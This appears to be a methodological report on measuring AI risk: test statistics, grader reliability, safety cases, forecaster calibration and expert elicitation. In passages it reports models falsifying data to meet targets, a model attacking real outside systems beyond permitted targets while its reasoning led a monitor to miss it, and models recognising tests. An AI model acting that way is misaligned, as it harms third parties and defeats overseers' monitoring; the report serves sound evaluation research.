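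For rare faults, better tests help more than additional ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of skilled attackers would draw the harmful behaviour out of 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails against a new model, the probability that the model is dangerous should fall from 50% to 10%. Testers with a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match this if dangerous models showed the behaviour 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.05%. If the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure only lowers the probability to 40%. To estimate the team's success rate against dangerous models, developers have to try the attack on a model they know is dangerous, and Kaur finds that they almost never publish the result. An attack of a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, counts as one trial.

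### Repeated runs of the same scenario

The 300 runs may not be independent. Suppose testers wrote 30 scenarios and ran each ten times. A model that behaves well in the first run of a scenario will probably behave well in the second, so the later runs add less information. Statisticians describe this with a correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same outcome), and a "design effect":

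design effect = 1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs count as 300/5.5, or about 55. The upper limit rises from 1% to about 5%.

This figure is rough. Kaur warns that the design effect approximates the spread of results and doesn't strictly belong in the formula for clean runs. A beta-binomial model is better because it gives each scenario its own failure rate. With the same correlation of 0.5, the limit is then about 3.4%. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, there would effectively be only 30 tests, and the limit would be 9.5%.

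A clean result can't show which correlation is right, because all 300 outcomes are identical. The assessor has to take a figure from a related behaviour, or from another model that sometimes failed. If neither is available, the safest course is to count scenarios instead of runs.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, did this. They put 12 models through 40 scenarios in which breaking a rule would help the model to hit a performance target. In one, a model recruiting patients for a clinical trial could reach its quota by falsifying lab results. Each scenario came in two versions, and Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs. If the runs had been independent, the upper limit would have been about 4.5%. Li and colleagues counted the 40 scenarios and reported 8.81%. (Both figures use a slightly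 stricter convention than the rule of three, with 2.5% in place of 5%.)

They also ran every model with almost no randomness in its answers, so the result doesn't show how often a model would fail if users made the same request many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that repeated sampling with normal randomness eventually produced a harmful answer to many more queries than had seemed unsafe at first.

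Developers often leave out the figures that readers need for these corrections. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but did not publish how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Kaur points out that readers therefore can't work out the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses. In nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of harmful cases and trials, and none with the correlation.

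### Graders that miss cases

A person or an AI model has to judge whether each run contained the behaviour, and AI models now do much of this grading. If the grader catches only 80% of real cases, a test that finds none gives an upper limit only on the rate of cases the grader would catch. The assessor has to divide that limit by 0.8 to get a limit on the rate of all cases.

| What the assessor assumes about the 300 clean runs | 95% upper limit | Cases this allows in a million uses |
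|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, perfect grader | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 30 scenarios run ten times each, correlation 0.5 | 5.3% | 53,000 |
| The same, with a grader that misses a fifth of cases | 6.7% | 67,000 |

The catch rate is uncertain too. If testers slipped ten known cases into the transcripts and the grader found eight, the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 49%. Dividing by that figure raises the limit to about 11%. (Combining two 95% limits in this way guarantees only 90% for the result.)

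The known cases also need to resemble the ones that matter, because graders can miss a whole class of behaviour. An average catch rate of 80% is no help if the grader misses the worst cases. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its models' attacks on outside organisations. Monitors that read the models' reasoning caught all but the attack involving Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the attacks. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

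### How far graders agree about severity

A severity score is harder to check than a yes-or-no judgement, because there is often no right answer to compare it with. Researchers instead measure how well graders agree.

The plain percentage of agreement is misleading when most cases are harmless. Suppose two graders each flag 5 of 100 transcripts, and never the same one. They agree on 90% of the transcripts without agreeing on a single bad one. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

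kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people flagging 5% of transcripts at random would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Observed agreement of 90% therefore gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as when one grader gives a 3 and the other a 4. Krippendorff's alpha works in a similar way and can handle more than two graders.

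Both statistics become unstable when almost every label is the same. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had AI judges assess the same responses in six languages. When deciding whether a response was a refusal, one judge gave matching verdicts 99.88% of the time and had an alpha of 0.86. Another gave matching verdicts 99.89% of the time but had an alpha of 0.00. Readers therefore need both the percentage and the corrected figure.

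Four recent studies compare human graders with each other and with an AI grader:

- In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether chatbot responses broke a particular rule.
- In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), two people sorted 100 responses into ordered categories, as part of research on whether instructions to pursue profit make models behave badly.
- In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 50 people recruited online scored conversations from 1 to 5.
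- In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), two students rated the intensity of chatbot behaviours, such as reinforcing a user's delusions, at every turn of 56 conversations.

| Study | Human with human | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Kappa 0.76 | Kappa 0.71 |
| *The Profit Alignment Problem* | Kappa 0.56, weighted 0.81 | Kappa 0.55 and 0.82, weighted 0.77 and 0.93 |
| *Pressure Reveals Character* | Alpha 0.73 | Correlation 0.84 |
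| *LLM Spirals of Delusion* | Correlation 0.41 | Correlations 0.51 and 0.50 |

The AI graders agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In the last study this is a weak standard, since the two students often disagreed about intensity. A correlation can also overstate agreement, because two graders can correlate perfectly while one always scores two levels higher. A good overall figure can hide disagreement near a cut-off. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, the AI grader's scores were on average about half a point from the human mean, but when the researchers sorted the scores into pass, borderline and fail, the AI and the humans agreed only 70% of the time.

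AI graders can also agree with each other and all be wrong. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposed a seven-level severity scale for the actions of AI agents, from no harm (level 0) to a chain of escalating harmful actions (level 6). Three AI judges from different companies scored 188 episodes with very high agreement (an alpha of 0.91). The study took the true levels from a programmed rule, not from human graders. All three judges scored every true level 6 episode as level 4, because they scored the worst single action and missed the escalation. There were very few level 6 episodes, so the error barely affected the alpha, but these episodes matter most for a rating of catastrophic risk.

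AI judges seem to have particular trouble grading long records. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), they agreed well with three human annotators on specific faults in coding agents' work, but struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking all its actions through a long log. Sabotage spread over many small steps would presumably be at least as hard to grade.

Severity scores also depend on which judge assigns them. Li and colleagues used four AI judges to score violations from 0 to 5, with an alpha of 0.81 and no human check. In one run of the clinical trial scenario, two judges gave a 4, meaning deliberate falsification of data, and the other two gave a 0, meaning completely legitimate. Three of the four judges also found violation rates for their own model that were 2.5 to 5 percentage points lower than the other judges found. Li and colleagues therefore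 excluded each judge from scoring its own model's runs.

These studies cover misbehaviour that is mild compared with the catastrophes in developers' risk reports. They don't show how closely graders would agree on whether an act of sabotage raised the risk of a catastrophe by 10% or 50%. A developer that relies on severity scores should at least publish how far its graders differed on the highest-scoring cases.

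### What no interval covers

Even with a perfect grader and independent runs, the limit applies only to the kind of inputs in the test. Kaur shows that a clean test puts no upper limit on the rate in real use unless the assessor assumes that the test and real use are similar. The model could fail only on a type of request that is almost absent from the test but common in use. Small differences between scenarios can also change the rate a great deal, so a test's result can depend heavily on which scenarios the testers happen to write. Two of Li and colleagues' scenarios asked a model to check experimental data against a statistical threshold and write a report. Across the models, 66.7% of runs ended in misconduct when the report was for a journal submission, and 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal.

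More runs don't solve the problem of models that recognise tests. If a model decides early on that it is being tested and behaves accordingly, a thousand clean runs show little more than one would.

After the security incidents, Anthropic built a similar exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so 30% may overstate how often they would do so against a real target. But Mythos 5 also repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation during the original incident, when it was attacking real systems. Anthropic now thinks that it relied too heavily on such statements in its first account.

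Assessors also can't give an uncertainty interval for a threat they haven't thought of. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Its first search also missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic has since added tests for this kind of exercise and expects that other gaps remain.

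The rate of a behaviour is only part of a risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. To estimate the probability of harm from a model that can answer a set of virology questions, assessors also need to know who would try to misuse it, what else they would need and what might stop them. Test data rarely cover these factors, so assessors usually have to ask experts for estimates.

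Assessors can grade the underlying knowledge and report that grade beside the interval, much as GRADE does for medical evidence. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends labelling the knowledge strong, moderate or weak. The paper is about hiring software, where researchers had reported 75% of fairness results with no estimate of variability. For a catastrophic risk, an assessor might write: "0 cases in 300 runs of 30 scenarios; upper limit about 7% after allowing for grader error; weak knowledge, because the model often recognised the tests."

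### Confidence in a whole safety argument

A rating usually rests on several pieces of evidence, and somebody has to judge what they support together. Engineers in other industries do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence to a claim such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries out Assurance 2.0, one method for assessing such arguments, on the claim that an AI model could not give dangerous help with cyberattacks.

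Assurance 2.0 has three stages. Developers first build the positive case by breaking the main claim into smaller ones until each rests directly on evidence. They then look for *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim, its evidence or the step between them might fail. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to join this search, since developers have a motive to find their own systems safe. Until the developers resolve a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. Finally, they list the minor doubts that remain and decide whether to accept them.

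Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that a company would take its model offline within seven days of a new type of AI-enabled attack. The claim depends on three others: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five days, and the company shuts the model down within one more. The evidence for the last claim is a successful drill. A defeater is that executives might not follow the protocol when a real shutdown would cost the company money.

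Assurance 2.0 also allows assessors to give each component a probability of being true and combine them. (Barrett and colleagues call this probability "confidence".) If all the components are necessary and independent, the probability of the whole is their product. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. Their example has seven components, including assumptions such as "the steps follow each other without delay". With invented values such as 60% for detection, 90% for revision and 80% for shutdown, the product is about 20%, and the cautious method gives zero. To reach 95% overall, every component would need about 99.3%:

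0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

This is a small fragment of a much larger argument, and few claims about how executives or attackers will behave could ever reach 99.3%.

According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, think the absolute value of the overall number means little, partly because the starting probabilities are hard to pin down and partly because small doubts add up in any long argument. A thorough case can score worse than a careless one, since every additional claim that carries any doubt lowers the total. Barrett and colleagues also cite an earlier interview study in which 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of putting numbers on confidence in safety cases, and only one had a positive view.

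Assuming independence causes errors in both directions. When an argument depends on every claim being true, and the claims tend to be true or false together, multiplying their probabilities gives too low a result. When an argument relies on backup safeguards, the error is more dangerous because it understates the chance that they all fail. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at once only 0.1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if one shared weakness causes all their failures. Anthropic's August argument has this problem because so many of its claims share one premise.

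Bloomfield and Rushby think the numbers are useful for comparisons. In Barrett and colleagues' example, settling the doubt about detection would raise that component from 60% to 85%, and the product by about 42%. Settling the doubt about shutdown would raise its component from 80% to 90%, and the product by about 13%. So the company should probably work on detection first, even if nobody believes the 20% figure.

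## How well calibrated assessors are

Assessors usually have to judge the probabilities in a safety case themselves, because test data rarely settle them. How much a reader should trust these judgements depends partly on how often similar ones have proved right. The largest studies of this question come from intelligence and defence, so applying their results to AI ratings relies partly on analogy.

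### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Internal versions of the analysts' reports gave each forecast a probability from 0/10 to 10/10. For example, one forecast was a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later judged whether each event had happened.

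The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes split into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The variance, 0.240, is the score someone would get by stating the events' overall frequency as the probability every time. The analysts did much better because they could tell likely events from unlikely ones. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Its square root, 12.7 percentage points, is the typical gap.

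Most of this gap was underconfidence. Events that the analysts called likely happened even more often than they stated, and events that they called unlikely happened even less often. Mandel and Barnes therefore applied a mechanical correction to each stated probability p:

corrected probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

If a is greater than 1, the formula pushes every probability towards 0 or 1. The best value of a was 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92% and 90% into about 99%. The typical gap fell to 4.2 points. The analysts' scale had only nine values, so Mandel and Barnes also rounded each corrected figure to the nearest one, which gave a gap of 4.6 points.

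They chose the value 2.2 because it worked best on these same forecasts, so the gain on new forecasts could be smaller. They advise other offices to study their own record before adopting the correction. The rounded version would be a bad idea for catastrophic risks in any case, because it turns every 10% into zero.

Mandel and Barnes left vague forecasts out of their main analysis. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. Other forecasts had no number because the analyst had used words like "could" or "might". When Mandel and Barnes included the forecasts with unclear outcomes, using partial scores, the Brier score rose to 0.090. When they counted the forecasts without numbers as 50%, it was 0.097. Both are still good scores, but the main analysis would have excluded a rating with no stated event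 or period.

Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 were clear enough to score. This time they converted the analysts' words into numbers. The analysts again showed good discrimination and underconfidence, and the study found no evidence that they did well mainly because the topics were easy.

### National security officials

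Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite bias in a larger group of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were attending one of four defence colleges. Each participant read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each one was true, for a total of 63,130 judgements. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

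| What the officials stated | How often the statement was true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 57% |
| 10% | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

When officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse than that. The statements they thought more likely were more often true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

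The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were given. In one experiment, half of them estimated the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chances of the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110%.

The same thing could easily happen with AI ratings. Reviewers who assess the claim "this model has no dangerous goals" may be more reassured than reviewers who assess the claim "this model has dangerous goals", even if both groups read the same evidence. A developer could check for this by giving each version of the claim to half of its reviewers.

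### Why the two studies disagree

According to the fitted formula, an event that the Canadian analysts put at 10% had a true probability of about 1%. For an event that Friedman's officials put at 10%, the true probability was 32%. A reader who sees "10%" in a risk report without knowing which group the assessor resembles could therefore be wrong by a factor of about 40.

The two groups had very different tasks. The analysts were specialists writing about their own regions. They consulted colleagues, and a manager reviewed each forecast. The officials answered a survey on a wide range of topics, and Friedman describes the results as a measure of their intuitions, which are only one input to real decisions.

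The analysts were also accountable to sceptical readers. Mandel and Barnes think this made the analysts cautious, which fits their finding that underconfidence was greater for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policymakers. Neither study varied accountability experimentally, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

Feedback only partly explains how well calibrated people are. Weather forecasters are known for good calibration, and *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* links overconfidence to how often and in what form people learn the outcomes of their predictions. But the Canadian analysts received no systematic scores either, and they were still well calibrated.

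How well calibrated assessors appear also depends on the choice of questions. An assessor who is 80% sure of every answer will look underconfident on a set of questions where 94% of the answers are right, and overconfident on a set where only 60% are. The Canadian analysts chose what to forecast and how to word it, while Friedman chose the statements for the officials. An article about the Canadian study in the magazine Policy Options points out that it is difficult to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. But the choice of questions can't fully explain why the analysts were underconfident and the officials overconfident, because the analysts were more underconfident on the harder forecasts, and the officials were overconfident on almost any subset of their questions.

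Smaller studies of intelligence work have had mixed results. According to Friedman, Nicholas Miller found that 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US intelligence estimates were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that 99 forecasts by US analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

Like the Canadian analysts, the people who rate AI models are specialists with time to think, and they often have reviewers. But developers also rate their own products, and experts can be very optimistic about their own projects. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, the leaders of medical trials gave their trials an average 59.6% chance of achieving the main result, but 43.3% of the trials did. They gave an average 72.2% chance of finishing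 on time, but 13.4% did. Their Brier score for finishing on time was 0.52, about twice as bad as answering 50% every time.

### Forecasts about AI

Most forecasts of AI capabilities that researchers have scored were too low. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of very accurate predictions on other topics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

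Four surprises are weaker evidence of bad calibration than they look, because they all probably have the same cause, faster general progress in AI. The forecasters also didn't underestimate technology in general. They greatly overestimated how much cheaper hydrogen made with renewable electricity would become and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

The institute found a similar error in forecasts about biology. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, it asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

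The mistake about timing also affected the risk estimates. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached this level on the test. By the experts' own reasoning, the 0.3% estimate was out of date almost as soon as they gave it.

A later study by the institute found an error in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had AI models.

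| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The success rates come from only a handful of people in each group, so the true effect of AI is uncertain, but the median forecast of 27% was far too high. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest off. Across the two studies, experts expected AI to do well on a written test much later than it did, and to help novices in a laboratory more than it did. An assessor who responded to the first study by raising every estimate of AI's abilities would have done worse in the second.

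Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experts' estimate of 1.5% if AI passed the virology test, which it had done by then. Parry's respondents were different people, used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, and may have expected safeguards to help. Still, the discrepancy suggests that readers should be careful with statements of the form "the risk would be five times higher if AI could do this".

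The institute's monthly panel on AI has repeatedly expected slower progress than occurred, although its members seem to take the task seriously. The median time spent on each of the first three surveys was 44 minutes, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In late 2025, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. (A reader's comment on the article adds that this meant five problems out of 15, so the figure is quite noisy.)

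The panel was surprised again in spring 2026. It was asked to predict the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert's answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

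The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Nobody can score those forecasts yet. The panel's errors on short-term questions are a reason to suspect the dates are too late, but they don't show by how much.

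People who expect fast progress have done better on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 forecasters, half of whom expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. The whole group's median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two.

The forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own published risk ratings during 2025, which makes this the most direct test here of forecasts about AI ratings:

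| Change in OpenAI's rating | Median probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes |

These medians have a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question. Three changes at one company are far too few to measure calibration, and the questions were about how OpenAI would classify its models, not how dangerous the models were. The forecasters also gave a 40% probability to a higher rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category, so nobody could score that forecast.

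### Judging how much AI speeds up one's own work

Ratings for automated research depend on how much AI speeds up a developer's own staff, and companies such as Anthropic have surveyed their employees about it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can judge this speedup. In their trial for METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task.

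The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI. The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown might have been slight, but even the lower end is far from a 20% saving. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

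The programmers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about whether AI helped. A good record on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of good judgement on another, even when both are about the same work.

In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) no longer found the slowdown. Ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because many programmers declined to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

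It is less clear whether people still overestimate the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR then examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them and is confident that both had overstated the gain.

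### What improves calibration

A short warning can help people who are overconfident. Friedman gave a random subset of the officials a warning, which took about two minutes to read, about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, about 6% better than the 0.291 for officials who did not see it, but still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Nearly all of the gain came from greater caution. Each person took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

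Longer training can also improve people's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, studied the Good Judgment Project, in which volunteers predicted world events. Some took training that taught them, among other things, to start from a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases. For example, to estimate how likely outsiders are to get around a new model's safeguards within six months, an assessor would first find out how often this happened to earlier models. Training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together all improved calibration and discrimination. The project's forecasters were only about 3 percentage points overconfident to begin with, and training and teamwork together reduced this to about 1 point.

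Forecasts based on reference classes and past trends are hard to improve on. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. Epoch AI's forecasters were furthest off on the cybersecurity benchmark, apparently in part because they argued from how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend.

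Feedback doesn't always improve calibration. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 34 trainee doctors received feedback and 35 did not. Feedback did not improve overall calibration, and the doctors who received it became more underconfident about the cases they had diagnosed correctly. Experience without measurement can also fail to help. By the end of METR's trial, the programmers had spent many hours using AI tools but had no comparison of their times with and without AI, and they still believed the tools had saved them time.

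METR's employees reported smaller gains from AI than any other group in its 2026 survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that they lowered their answers because they knew about the earlier trial. They may also have lowered them too far, or their work may have differed from that of the other groups.

An assessor needs to know the direction of a bias before correcting it. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that telling all analysts to beware of overconfidence could mainly make them underconfident. Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to treat the probability as closer to 60% than 90%. This would have made the Canadian analysts' forecasts less accurate. If an event they rated 90% likely really had a 99% probability, lowering the forecast to 60% would raise the expected Brier score from 0.018 to 0.162.

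A developer should therefore score its own assessors, on questions like the ones they normally answer, before it trains them or adjusts their figures.

### Very small probabilities

Even an assessor with an excellent record may be badly wrong about very unlikely events. Researchers can check 70% estimates fairly quickly. If a well-calibrated assessor gives this figure for 100 unrelated events, between about 61 and 79 of them should happen, so a count of only 50 would indicate a problem.

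The same check doesn't work for estimates of 0.1%. If an assessor gives this figure for 100 events and none of them happens, the estimate may be correct, but there would also be a 37% chance of seeing none if the true probability were 1%. Even much larger samples help little. If all 1,514 Canadian forecasts had been 0.1% and perfectly calibrated, we would expect one or two of the events to happen. If the true probability were twice as high, there would still be about a 40% chance of seeing two or fewer.

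The Canadian scale had no values between 0 and 10%, so the study couldn't test the analysts' calibration in the range that matters most for catastrophic risks.

An assessor also cannot safely extend a correction from moderate probabilities to tiny ones. The Canadian formula, with *a* at 2.2, would turn a stated 0.1% into about 1 in 4 million. The formula would need an *a* of about 0.34 to turn the officials' 10% into the 32% that Friedman observed, and that value would turn 0.1% into almost 9%. Neither result is believable as an estimate of a real risk. Both corrections come from large studies of professionals, yet at 0.1% they differ by a factor of more than 300,000.

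Ordinary accuracy scores can also reward forecasters for routinely dismissing unlikely events. The no-change rule did well in the 2022 tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who dismisses every possible catastrophe will usually have a good record until one occurs.

Researchers have found little link between accuracy on questions they can score and beliefs about extreme risks. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. In the study by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates of the risk of a large outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Among the 15 people who had predicted the laboratory trial most accurately, it still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a range of more than 70-fold.

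## Asking a panel of experts for estimates

Good scores on ordinary forecasting questions are weak evidence that a person can judge extreme risks, so a developer can't simply publish its best forecaster's figure. It can ask a panel of experts instead, but their answers depend heavily on how it asks.

An *elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from experts. One of the simpler ones is the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) explains it for doctors planning rare-disease trials with very little data. The primer doesn't discuss AI, but most of its advice also applies to AI.

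### The IDEA protocol step by step

1. The organisers define the quantity in terms that the experts know from their work. Doctors might estimate how many of 20 patients would recover. For an AI rating, the question could be: "Out of 1,000 companies that give this model access to their production systems for a year, at how many will it disable a safety monitor without staff noticing for more than a week?" Two specialists from outside the panel check the wording.
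2. The organisers recruit 10 to 20 experts with varied views, preferably people with no stake in the result. They note why anyone declines, in case the reasons are related to the answers those people would have given. Everyone on the panel receives the same file of evidence.
3. Each expert works alone and gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best estimate. The expert then states how likely it is, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest.
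4. The organisers show everyone's answers without names, and a facilitator asks why they differ.
5. Each expert answers the same questions again, privately.
6. An analyst combines the second set of answers, and the experts check the result.

The discussion doesn't have to end in agreement. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the protocol to rank emerging issues and sought agreement only on what the terms meant. Experts may find that they have been answering different questions, for example if one counted incidents in test environments and the others did not. The private second round lets a junior expert keep an unpopular estimate after a famous colleague has argued against it.

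Jiang and colleagues warn that years of experience and publication records are poor predictors of an expert's accuracy. This fits the laboratory trial in which virologists made the worst forecasts. Experts still need to know the subject well enough to understand the questions. Organisers can teach them the format with a practice question, such as the temperature at noon tomorrow.

The evidence for the protocol comes from questions whose answers researchers could check. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that groups using the protocol have accurately predicted which research findings would replicate. Nobody can check estimates of AI catastrophes this way, so the protocol's value for them has to be inferred from its results on other subjects.

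### Putting ranges on the same footing

Since experts choose their own confidence levels, two identical ranges can mean different things. An analyst therefore converts them to a common level, such as 90%. A common rule is to stretch each side of the range in proportion:

new lowest value = best − (best − lowest) × 90% / stated confidence

new highest value = best + (highest − best) × 90% / stated confidence

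Suppose three experts answer the question about 1,000 companies:

| Expert | Lowest, best, highest | Stated confidence | Range at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 40 | 50% | 2 to 56 |
| B | 10, 20, 40 | 90% | 10 to 40 |
| C | 1, 5, 50 | 60% | −1 to 72.5 |

A and B wrote down the same numbers, but A's 90% range is almost twice as wide as B's. Averaging the original ranges would give the panel a range of 7 to 43. Averaging the converted ranges, with C's impossible −1 replaced by zero, gives 4 to 56.

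The rule is crude. If A's uncertainty followed a bell curve, a 90% range would be about 2.4 times as wide as a 50% range, whereas the rule makes it only 1.8 times as wide. It also gives impossible values for rare events, as with expert C. The alternative is to fit a probability curve to each expert's answers and choose a type of curve that can't go below zero. One such curve, the PERT distribution, has a simple formula for its mean:

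mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

If expert C's curve ran from 0 to 100 with a peak at 5, the mean would be (0 + 20 + 100)/6 = 20, four times C's best estimate. An analyst who averaged only the best estimates would miss this difference.

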